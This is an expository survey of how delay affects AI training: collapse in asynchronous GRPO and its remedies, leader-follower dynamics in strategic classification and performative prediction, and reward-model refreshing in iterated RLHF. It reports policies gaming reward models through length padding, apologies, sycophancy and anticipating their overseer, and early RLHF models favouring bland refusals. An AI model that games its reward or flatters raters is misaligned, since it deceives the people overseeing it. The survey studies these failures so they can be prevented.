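Some responses a language model writes during reinforcement learning are far longer than others. In a *synchronous* system, the trainer waits for the longest response in each batch before it updates the policy, which leaves many processors idle. In an *asynchronous* system, some processors generate responses continuously while others train. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that an update on six processors took about 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training.

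The processors that generate responses use a copy of the policy, and the learner sends them new weights only from time to time. Li and colleagues divide the resulting lag into lag from generation and lag from waiting in a queue. If version 40 of the policy generates a response, and the learner is at version 43 when the response is finished and at version 48 when it trains on the response, then generation adds three updates of lag and the queue adds five.

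Delay can cause trouble even when the evaluator is up to date. In the experiments described here, a program usually checks answers to mathematics problems against a standard that never changes. Its scores are correct, but they apply to responses that the current policy might no longer give.

Developers partly compensate for the delay with an *importance ratio*, the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. A response that has become twice as probable counts double. Some ratios become extreme, so many algorithms *clip* them, limiting their effect beyond some threshold.

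Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm that uses clipping. It samples a group of responses to each problem, then scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then raises the probability of responses with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores.

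### A stability boundary and a collapse clock

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied delay and step size together. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Each update used 256 problems with eight responses each. Every $S$ updates, the trainer refreshed the copy of the model that generated responses, so the copy's lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ updates and then returned to 0. They varied both $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each step. They used no correction for stale data beyond GRPO's own clipping.

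They define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the mean reward on training problems. They date it to the first refreshed copy whose responses show the drop. The two models gave identical results. The table shows the update at which each combination collapsed.

| Synchronisation interval $S$ | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
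| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product $S\eta$. Every run with a product of up to $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run from $3.2\times10^{-6}$ upwards collapsed. In further runs of the larger model at $S=32$, a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$, for a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$, was stable for about 1,400 updates, which narrowed the gap. So a developer who doubles the synchronisation interval has to halve the learning rate, roughly as in the delay equation. The learner can safely move about the same distance between refreshes, however many updates that takes.

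The timing of a collapse depended only on the learning rate. In all nine collapsing combinations for each Llama model, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Song and colleagues call this product a cumulative learning-rate budget. The exact agreement is partly due to rounding, because they could observe a collapse only at a refresh. At $S=32$ and the highest learning rate, the collapse appeared in the first refreshed copy. Allowing for this rounding, they calculate that any single budget between $2.88\times10^{-5}$ and $3.2\times10^{-5}$ would fit every run.

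They also trained Qwen3-8B, a larger model, on a different set of problems with $S$ fixed at 16. It collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three higher learning rates, which gives a budget of $6.4\times10^{-5}$, twice the Llama value. At $10^{-7}$ it was still stable after about 800 updates, although this budget implies collapse at 640. Both the model and the data differed, so either could account for the larger budget. Because $S$ was fixed, this experiment also cannot show whether the budget depends on $S$.

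### A smaller step may only postpone the collapse

At $S=32$, cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ only delayed the collapse, from update 32 to update 320, because the run was still above the boundary. A further cut of 20%, to $8\times10^{-8}$, took it below the boundary. Since rewards often rise before they fall, a developer who stopped the $10^{-7}$ run after 300 updates would probably conclude that the first cut had worked.

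Training must continue past the budget to show whether a change prevents collapse or only delays it. At a step size of $8\times10^{-8}$, the Llama budget would run out after 400 updates, so a stable run of 1,400 updates is good evidence that the change did more than delay collapse. Song and colleagues therefore recommend a coarse sweep to locate the boundary and estimate the budget, then a test over the full intended length of training.

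*Stale but Stable (2026)* shows that comparing runs by their early scores can favor one that later collapses. In its experiments, a run with a lag of 1 stayed near 0.30 on an evaluation benchmark, while a run with a lag of 8 reached about 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449.

One possible warning sign of collapse is the cosine similarity of successive gradients, which measures whether consecutive batches push the learner's parameters in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Song and colleagues' stable runs it settled near zero, while at the two highest learning rates it stayed elevated for much of the run. Near the boundary, however, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse, so a long period of low similarity is weak evidence of safety.

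In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) got earlier warnings from the same measure when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. With a lag of 8, the similarity spiked around step 180 and the reward collapsed around step 220. With a lag of 16, the similarity rose as early as step 80 and the reward collapsed around step 150. These runs used a high learning rate, at which Song and colleagues also saw elevated similarity well before the end.

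Most of the evidence for the boundary comes from single runs. Song and colleagues used one random seed for each combination in the main grid and repeated only the 3-billion-parameter runs at $S=32$, with three seeds. At every learning rate in the grid, all three seeds collapsed at the same refresh, although at this interval the collapses could still have been up to 31 updates apart. The three-seed tests of stable runs lasted 500 updates, which is longer than the budget at $8\times10^{-8}$ and $7\times10^{-8}$ but shorter than the budget at the two lowest rates. At those two rates, the evidence for long-run stability comes from one seed each.

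### Drift instead of overshoot

The delay equation and the GRPO experiments share a limit on the product of step size and delay, but they fail in different ways. In the delay equation, every correction would point towards the target if the measurement were current. The system fails because it overshoots, turns back too late and overshoots further. Song and colleagues propose that a learner using old data instead keeps moving in one direction, because errors from that data reinforce the movement that produced them.

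Their argument starts with the distance the learner has moved since the last refresh. Each update moves it by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$, so after $d_t$ updates the systematic error in the gradient satisfies

$$\|\delta_t\| \le C\,\eta\,d_t,$$

where $C$ depends on the model and the training set-up. This upper limit grows between refreshes and drops to zero at each one. Averaged over a whole interval, it is proportional to $\eta(S-1)/2$.

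The inequality limits the size of the error but not its direction. The error could reinforce recent movement, for example, through GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the success rate on a hard problem has risen from 10% to 20% since the last refresh. In a large group, the standard deviation is 0.3 at the old rate and 0.4 at the new one. Old data therefore push the learner about a third harder than fresh data would in the direction it has already moved. On easy problems the effect reverses, and clipping also tends to oppose the drift. The standard-deviation effect vanishes in groups of two or three responses. The net direction is therefore an assumption of the model and is not derived from GRPO.

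If the net effect is reinforcing, a simple model produces a threshold. Let $s_n$, between 0 and 1, measure how consistently the updates after the $n$th refresh point in one direction. Once the ordinary learning signal has faded,

$$s_{n+1} = \Phi(\gamma s_n), \qquad \gamma \propto \eta\,\frac{S-1}{2}.$$

The function $\Phi$ increases and levels off at 1. One example in the paper is $\Phi(r) = r/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. Here, any common direction dies out when $\gamma$ is below 1. When $\gamma = 2$, the drift sustains itself and $s$ settles at about 0.87. Doubling $\gamma$ to 4 raises $s$ only to about 0.97.

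This levelling off would explain why the collapse time did not depend on $S$. Song and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so a stronger gradient does not produce a much larger step. Once the direction is consistent, the learner moves at a nearly constant speed $v$ per unit of learning rate. If it collapses after travelling a distance $R$, beyond which the training objective is no longer reliable, then the collapse time $t$ satisfies $\eta t = R/v$. The delay determines whether the drift sustains itself, but does not appear in this formula.

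The simple curve does not quite fit the data. Runs at the lowest collapsing product, $3.2\times10^{-6}$, were at most 25% above the boundary, where this $\Phi$ would give a consistency of no more than 0.6. They should have drifted much more slowly than runs far above the boundary, but they drifted on the same timescale. A steeper response could make the drift jump to nearly full speed at the threshold. The authors show that this is mathematically possible, but not that it happens in training. They have not yet tested the mechanism directly, for instance by comparing stale and fresh gradients for the same learner.

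The shared clock is also hard to reconcile with the delay equation. Swings grow very slowly just above the equation's limit, so a system there would take far longer to fail than one well above it.

Xu and colleagues found that runs collapsed sooner with more lag, a pattern the Llama experiments did not show. At the same learning rate, their Qwen3-1.7B runs collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 for lags of 8, 16 and 32. This is consistent with the drift model if the drift speed has not yet levelled off, because more lag then means faster drift. But a budget measured at one synchronisation interval may then be wrong at another.

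Older theory on delayed gradient descent is closer to the delay equation. It assumes a fixed objective whose gradient arrives late, and its guarantees require the step size to shrink as the delay grows. In GRPO, delay also changes which responses the learner sees and how much each counts. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* points out that applying the full importance ratio to each whole response makes the gradient correct on average for the current policy, however old the data are. But delay spreads the ratios further apart, which makes the gradient noisier, and the clipping that developers use to control this noise introduces bias.

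The paper's convergence bound for its own algorithm still contains the average of $(\eta\tau)^4$ over responses, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is a response's delay. Because of the fourth power, one response that is 100 updates old adds as much to this term as 10,000 responses that are 10 updates old. The average delay can therefore be low even when a few old responses account for most of the term.

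### Remedies that keep the learning rate

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ under high lag made collapse less likely, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower final accuracy. In a separate test with a lag of 12, adding a small KL penalty to the reward did not prevent collapse and lowered the best accuracy. They and other groups therefore looked for ways to train on stale data at the usual learning rate of $10^{-6}$. At that rate, the boundary for the uncorrected Llama models would limit the synchronisation interval to about two updates.

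**Variance control.** Huang and colleagues trace the collapse to a few responses that dominate the update. The importance ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its individual *tokens* (words or parts of words), so small changes multiply. If each of 2,000 tokens has become 0.1% more probable, the whole response has become about 7.4 times as probable. The *effective sample size* shows how much this matters. For importance ratios $w_i$ it is

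$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If nine responses have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 11, the batch of ten has an effective sample size of only about three. In their runs, the effective sample size fell before the policy diverged and the reward dropped. Their method takes the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch, divides it by the same fraction in on-policy training, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. In the example, this would cut the learning rate to about 55% of its original value if on-policy batches had equal ratios. The method also subtracts from the rewards a baseline chosen to minimise the noise that the most influential responses add.

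With a lag of 10, this method brought Qwen2.5-7B to 71.6% on a mathematics test using 93 GPU-hours, while synchronous training reached 72.0% using 134. Training was more fragile on longer tasks in which the model called external tools, and a standard method that only capped the ratios collapsed at a lag of just 2. The variance-controlled run at the same lag matched synchronous accuracy 2.5 times faster. Huang and colleagues also report stable mathematics training with a lag of up to 128, although the speed gain levelled off at 10.

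Xu and colleagues' method, *gradient alignment control*, acts on the direction of the update instead. It compares each gradient with the previous one. If the cosine similarity is at most 0.05 in absolute value, it applies the update unchanged. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous direction, and at 0.3 or above it skips the update. Training stayed stable at lags of 8, 16 and 32. At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% across seven mathematics tests, compared with 48.0% for uncorrected stale training and 53.8% for synchronous training. The method would have less time to intervene near the stability boundary, where the similarity may rise only just before the collapse.

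*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* proposes capping the average importance ratio of each group of responses to the same problem. If four responses have ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, their average is 1.5. With a cap of 1.2, the method multiplies all four by 0.8. The responses keep their relative influence, whereas TIC-GRPO, an earlier algorithm, would discard the fourth. With Qwen3-1.7B and a fixed delay of 128 updates, the group cap reached 59.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 55.4% for TIC-GRPO and 35.3% for plain GRPO.

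The same paper compares several remedies under simulated delays that grow with response length. The delays averaged about 160 updates for the smallest model and 140 for the other two. The table gives average percentage accuracy over six mathematics tests, with several answers sampled per problem.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.6 | 28.0 | 36.1 |
| Gradient alignment control | 21.5 | 28.8 | 35.6 |
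| Variance control | 38.8 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| Group cap | 41.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

Gradient alignment control did no better than plain GRPO here, but these delays were more than four times the longest in Xu and colleagues' tests. The comparison also comes from the developers of the method that did best. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a remedy that works at a lag of 16 will work at 150.

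**Limits on lag.** Developers can also keep old responses out of training. Li and colleagues tested maximum lags of up to 8 with Qwen3-8B and found that higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at 8. But a strict limit may force processors to wait for each other. Rejecting responses by age alone can also remove harder problems from the training data, because they tend to need longer responses, which take more time to generate.

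The PACE method monitors the queue of finished responses. If 120 are waiting and the target is 90, it aims to reject a quarter of them. It ranks the responses by age. Time in the queue counts in full, but the lag from generation counts for less if the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written, so a long response isn't penalised just for taking a long time to generate.

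PACE reached an average of 41.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 36.3% for unfiltered asynchronous training and 41.1% for synchronous training. When the model could also run code, the figures were 47.9%, 29.2% and 45.1%. PACE works by keeping the data fresher, so these results do not show that learners can tolerate very old data. The filter slowed training only slightly, with an update taking about 28 seconds, two more than without it.

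## How relative update speed decides who adapts to whom

So far, the learner and the overseer have each reacted to the latest information they had, without looking ahead, and problems arose because that information was old. But a learner that is corrected repeatedly may come to expect the next correction and choose its behaviour accordingly. Whether this benefits the learner depends partly on which party updates faster.

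Game theorists study such situations as *Stackelberg games*, in which one player, the *leader*, acts first. The other, the *follower*, sees the action and chooses its *best response*, the action that minimises its own loss given what the leader did. A good leader therefore picks its action with that response in mind.

*Strategic classification* applies this idea to automated decisions. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, some applicants open many credit cards as an easy way to raise their scores. The bank is the overseer, and the applicants, or *agents*, are the learner. Researchers usually make the bank the leader. It deploys a scoring model, the applicants immediately adopt their best response, and the bank looks for the model with the lowest loss after that response.

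### The slower party leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that agents respond immediately. It divides time into *epochs*, in each of which the slower party updates once and the faster party then updates $\tau$ times. The agents' speed is given, but the overseer can choose its own. The overseer is *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the agents and *reactive* if it updates faster.

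If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that pass that filter. If the provider instead retrains it every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, the filter they see on Monday morning is replaced by lunchtime. The week's clicks then depend on how the retrained filters treat the new emails, so the spammers should choose emails that will still get through after the filter adapts to them. This makes the spammers the leader. In general, the slower party leads because its action stays in place long enough for the other to respond, and most of the slower party's loss depends on that response.

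The order of play can change how much gaming occurs. In a small invented game, agents inflate their scores by $\mu$, and the overseer subtracts its estimate $\theta$ of the inflation. The overseer's loss is $(\theta-\mu)^2$. The agents' loss is

$$(\mu-\theta-1)^2+\mu^2,$$

so they would like to inflate their scores by one unit more than the overseer subtracts, but inflation is costly.

If the overseer leads, the agents' best response is $\mu=(\theta+1)/2$. The overseer's loss is then $(\theta-1)^2/4$, so it chooses $\theta=1$. The agents respond with $\mu=1$, and their loss is 2. If the agents lead, the overseer matches whatever they do. The agents' loss is then $1+\mu^2$, so they choose $\mu=0$ and their loss falls to 1. The overseer's loss is zero in both cases, but gaming disappears when the overseer reacts quickly, because the agents no longer gain anything from extra inflation.

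A fast overseer can also create gaming. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of Uber drivers by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed that drivers sometimes logged off together and came back online once the pricing algorithm had detected a shortage and raised fares. Let $\mu$ be the artificial shortage and $\theta$ the surcharge. Suppose the platform's loss is again $(\theta-\mu)^2$, and the drivers' is $\mu^2-2\theta$. With a fixed surcharge, logging off only costs the drivers money, so $\mu=0$ and the platform sets $\theta=0$. With a fast algorithm, $\theta=\mu$, and the drivers minimise $\mu^2-2\mu$ by choosing $\mu=1$. If the platform also loses $\mu^2$ because riders cannot find a car, reacting quickly raises its loss from 0 to 1. Here the drivers gain from the overseer's reaction, which in the first game cancelled the benefit of gaming.

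### What the theorems assume

Zrnic and colleagues prove one main convergence theorem for each order of play. Both theorems assume that each side has a fixed loss function and a unique best response.

The first theorem covers a proactive overseer, which deploys slightly varied models, measures its loss after the agents have adapted, and moves towards the variations that did better. The theorem assumes that the overseer's loss after the agents respond is a convex function of its model and does not change abruptly. It also assumes that the agents' average loss within each epoch approaches the lowest possible value as $\tau$ grows. For very large $\tau$, the overseer's average excess loss over $T$ epochs, compared with the best model it could lead with, then falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs.

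The epochs need not be very long if the agents use gradient descent on a sufficiently curved loss and start each epoch where they ended the last one. If the curvature varies by a factor of ten across directions, the formula requires about 22 agent updates per epoch. If the agents started over in every epoch, a fixed $\tau$ would leave a permanent error.

The second theorem covers a reactive overseer that gets arbitrarily close to its best response within each epoch if $\tau$ is large enough. It assumes that the agents' strategy varies continuously with what has happened so far, and that their average loss, measured after the overseer reacts, approaches the lowest possible value. Both sides' average losses then approach those of the game in which the agents lead, though the theorem gives no rate. Its weak point is the assumption that the agents learn to take the overseer's reaction into account,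 because a fast overseer gives them a reason to learn this but doesn't make them able to.

Later work questions these assumptions about the agents. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that ordinary guarantees for learning agents do not carry over directly, because the available manipulations vary over time and may be infinite. Fast agents may also look ahead, for example by behaving atypically today to mislead the overseer about their preferences. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a leader can still learn effectively from such followers, at least on average over the followers' possible types, although an older result from dynamic pricing suggests it cannot.

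### Which order each side prefers

Either side may prefer to lead or to follow, depending on the losses. Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In their linear regression example, agents can shift their features by up to a distance $B$. With $B=2$ and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the overseer's avoidable loss is 0.4 if it leads and 0.25 if the agents lead, while the agents' gain rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Agents who lead shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the overseer give those features less weight. The example depends on the regression having no intercept. An intercept would absorb a shift that is the same for everyone, so the order would not affect the result.

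Their logistic regression example is more convincing, because only agents with a negative true label manipulate their features. The simulations used 100 data points, 50,000 epochs and $\tau=200$. With $B=2$ and a 10% or 50% chance of a positive label, both sides had lower losses when the agents led. With a 90% chance, or with $B=1$, the two equilibria coincided. Replacing the limit on manipulation with a penalty gave similar results. In every run the slower party learned from losses measured after the other's reaction, so the simulations do not show whether real agents would learn the same strategies.

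If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Spam is probably close to this case, so both sides have a reason to speed up. If both sides prefer to lead, each has a reason to slow down, and Zrnic and colleagues note that they might then never interact.

### When repeated retraining settles

Many overseers do not plan for the agents' response and just retrain on the latest data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses this practice. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In each round of retraining, the overseer deploys a model, observes the data people produce in response, and picks the model with the lowest average loss on those data for the next round.

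A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the one an overseer would choose as leader.

The stable prediction and the optimal prediction can differ. Suppose a coin's bias, meaning its chance of heads minus one half, is 0.2 plus a fifth of whatever bias the model predicts. Predicting 0.25 is stable, because the bias is then exactly 0.25. The optimal prediction under squared error is about 0.33, although the bias is then only about 0.27. Exaggerating the bias lowers the loss because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A lower loss therefore doesn't always mean a better outcome for the people the model makes predictions about.

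Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the model, $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient changes. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the score-inflation game, $\varepsilon=1/2$ and $\gamma=\beta$. An overseer that starts at 0 and retrains after each full response moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on toward 1, the outcome with the most gaming.

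A travel-time forecast, adapted from Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, shows how retraining can fail. A trip normally takes 30 minutes, but a forecast that is one minute too low attracts enough drivers to lengthen it by $\varepsilon$ minutes. Starting from a forecast of 20 minutes, retraining gives:

| Drivers' reaction $\varepsilon$ | Successive forecasts (minutes) | Result |
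|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20, 35, 27.5, 31.25 | converges to 30 |
| 1 | 20, 40, 20, 40 | cycles |
| 1.2 | 20, 42, 15.6, 47.3 | diverges |

Abrupt reactions can also cause cycles. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Schools react in a similarly abrupt way when they offer help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

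Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by letting the overseer choose at random among the models it has deployed. If its learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight, this mixture is nearly stable, however the population reacts. A single stable model may not exist, and when one does, finding it can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. In the 0-or-1 example, an overseer that retrains on all past data predicts values near 1/2 and has a squared error of about 1/4, compared with 1 if it uses only the latest outcome. But a stable mixture guarantees only that no single model would have done much better on the same data, so its loss can still be high.

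### Whether to wait between deployments

An overseer can wait to collect more data or to let the population settle. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied waiting for more data, with a population that reacts immediately. They compared deploying a model after every data point with collecting many data points between deployments. Frequent deployment generally did better when the population reacted weakly, and waiting did better when it reacted strongly.

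*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies populations that react gradually. It finds that retraining can converge without waiting for the population to settle. Its guarantee for immediate retraining requires fewer rounds, though waiting can reduce the number of retrainings. In one example, each outcome is 1 plus $\varepsilon$ times the previous outcome plus $\varepsilon$ times the current prediction. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, an overseer that retrains every round needs 11 rounds to remove 90% of its error, while one that waits five rounds between retrainings needs 6 retrainings but 30 rounds. Neither converges if $\varepsilon$ is above 1/2.

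Waiting can even cause the failure. Suppose the travel-time drivers overreact, with $\varepsilon=1.2$, but each day's trip time moves only halfway from the previous day's to what a full reaction would produce. If the provider retrains daily, it corrects its forecast before the drivers have finished overreacting, so its forecasts go from 20 to 31 to 29.9 minutes and settle at 30. If it waits for the full reaction each time, the forecasts diverge as in the table.

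Older data can have a similar damping effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on only the latest data. When drivers overreact immediately, an equal mix of data from the last two deployments is enough to make the forecasts converge. Old data helps stabilize the overseer here, although it contributed to collapse in asynchronous reinforcement learning.

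Waiting for people to adapt is least practical when they adapt slowly. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may settle within hours of a new recommendation, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) proposes estimating the long-run response from the early one, so that the overseer does not have to wait. Kehrenberg and colleagues still know of no solution for overseers who can learn about a slow response only from real deployments.

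### Does a policy in training anticipate its overseer?

Researchers disagree about who leads in RLHF. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer of the reward model as the leader and the policy optimiser as the follower, so reward hacking is the follower exploiting flaws in what the leader committed to. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, a method in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. The relative update speeds of the policy and the reward model partly explain the difference. The reward model acts as a leader if it stays fixed throughout a run, and as a follower if developers retrain it almost to convergence between policy updates.

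But a slow policy does not automatically plan like a leader. Gradient descent usually treats the overseer as fixed. In the score-inflation game with a fast overseer, the agents' loss is really $1+\mu^2$, with slope $2\mu$, which would take them to $\mu=0$. If they hold $\theta$ fixed when they calculate the slope, they get

$$2(\mu-\theta-1)+2\mu=2\mu-2 \quad\text{when } \theta=\mu,$$

which takes them to $\mu=1$. Gaming stays at its full level, and the agents lose 2, exactly as if the overseer had led. A fast overseer eliminates gaming only if the agents notice that it reacts.

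*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives the corresponding missing term for RLHF. A policy's full gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus a *steering term*, which describes how the policy's outputs will change the retrained reward model. Standard training omits the steering term, so the policy moves towards outputs that the current reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects the error, the policy may have moved on to other overrated outputs.

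A learner can account for the overseer's reaction without calculating this term. In *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026), the leader tests small variations of its action slowly enough for the follower to respond to each, so the results it learns from include the follower's response. Developers might produce a similar effect unintentionally if they compare training recipes using scores from a refreshed reward model. This selects for behaviour that does well after the overseer has reacted, even if the learner doesn't anticipate that reaction in any single run.

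It is unclear whether developers should want a policy to have foresight. In the surge-pricing game, foresight creates the gaming, because drivers who ignore the platform's reaction never log off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that foresight improves alignment, because a policy that expects retraining to correct an inflated score has less reason to pursue that score. This argument relies on accurate feedback. They also describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating its outputs. If flattery also sways the people who provide the feedback, a policy with foresight has more reason to flatter them.

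The experiments support the case for foresight mainly where feedback is accurate. In a simulation with a known true objective, standard training approached the best outcome and then drifted away, while training with an approximate steering term reached it. Standard training was most likely to fail this way when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective, and a larger reward model substantially improved its results.

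They also trained Llama-3.2-1B and had another model judge its answers to 817 questions. The version with an approximate steering term won 63% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, but calculating that term required the true preferences. A version that estimated the term from successive reward models won only 55%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The practical benefit is therefore small so far. The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best fit to the policy's outputs, which is not generally true of neural networks.

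The assumption of a fixed loss is also doubtful in AI training. In the score-inflation game, the agents stop gaming because it adds $\mu^2$ to their loss. Without that term, a fast overseer would leave them with a loss of 1 whatever they did, so gaming wouldn't help them, but nothing would reduce it either. For a policy, the nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, which developers can change during a project. Some iterative methods measure the penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original model, so any gaming the policy has already learned adds no penalty in the next round.

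## Refreshing the reward model between rounds of RLHF

Standard training doesn't teach a policy to anticipate the next reward model, so developers rely on each new reward model to correct the errors of the last one. This is done through *iterated RLHF*, which repeats the standard procedure in rounds. In each round, people compare the current policy's responses, and developers train a new reward model on these choices. They then optimise the policy against it and use the resulting policy to generate responses for the next round. The basic scheme keeps the reward model, which acts as the overseer, fixed for a whole run, during which the learner can update thousands of times. Some methods retrain the reward model during the run, and some use the reactions of product users instead of paid raters.

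### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

Padding shows how a rule that held in the training data can fail outside it. Suppose people like answers of about 300 words, but the policy's first answers are 50 to 250 words long. Within that range the longer answer usually wins, so the reward model can learn to score length. It then scores an 800-word answer above a 250-word one, although people would prefer the 250-word answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

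More comparisons of the early answers would not help, because none would include an 800-word answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows formally that the parameters of a reward model fitted to the original policy's responses do not converge to the right values for the updated policy, however many comparisons developers collect.

Optimisation also selects for the reward model's random errors. In a simple model from Gao and colleagues, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in the score reflects better quality. A policy trained on such a score improves more slowly than it seems to, but it doesn't get worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the eventual fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the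 reward model's training data.

A fixed evaluator can sometimes remain reliable as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge scored 25,600 responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy gained nothing by exploiting the judge. But the run was short and the questions had definite answers, so this is weak evidence about open-ended conversation.

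### Refresh schedules from 2017 to 2023

An early experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed what can happen without a refresh. People compared clips of an agent's behaviour that lasted one or two seconds, and a reward predictor learned from these comparisons while the agent trained on its predictions. Normally, new comparisons kept arriving during training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. These agents kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

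The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error was not the cause. The predictor learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so those clips presumably contained many examples of missed balls and few of points won.

Christiano and colleagues also made the labelling rate fall in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so each doubling of training time got the same number of labels. For example, there were as many between steps 1 million and 2 million as between 2 million and 4 million. This suits an agent that changes quickly at first and more slowly later. For the Atari games, they trained the predictor before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained predictor might irreversibly learn a bad policy.

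Later projects with language models refreshed the reward model in rounds. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this about once a week at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between two responses at each turn. The team added these choices to its existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing with the old ones. Optimised policies tend to give less varied responses, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

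Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helped because it was fresh or only because it added more data. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. They trained another with the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from early models' responses, responses preselected by a reward model, and recently trained policies' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but it used real people and models with 52 billion parameters.

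Even with refreshing, the reward model's task got harder as the policies improved, because their responses became harder to tell apart. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of choices between early models' responses but only 67% of choices between the latest policies' responses.

Refreshing the reward model also cannot help if crowdworkers answer the wrong question. At an earlier stage, many of the team's policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had chosen the *more harmful* of two responses. The reward model learned from these choices what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like, and it scored bland refusals near the top. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. The team partly fixed it by training on a larger share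 of helpfulness prompts, and proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

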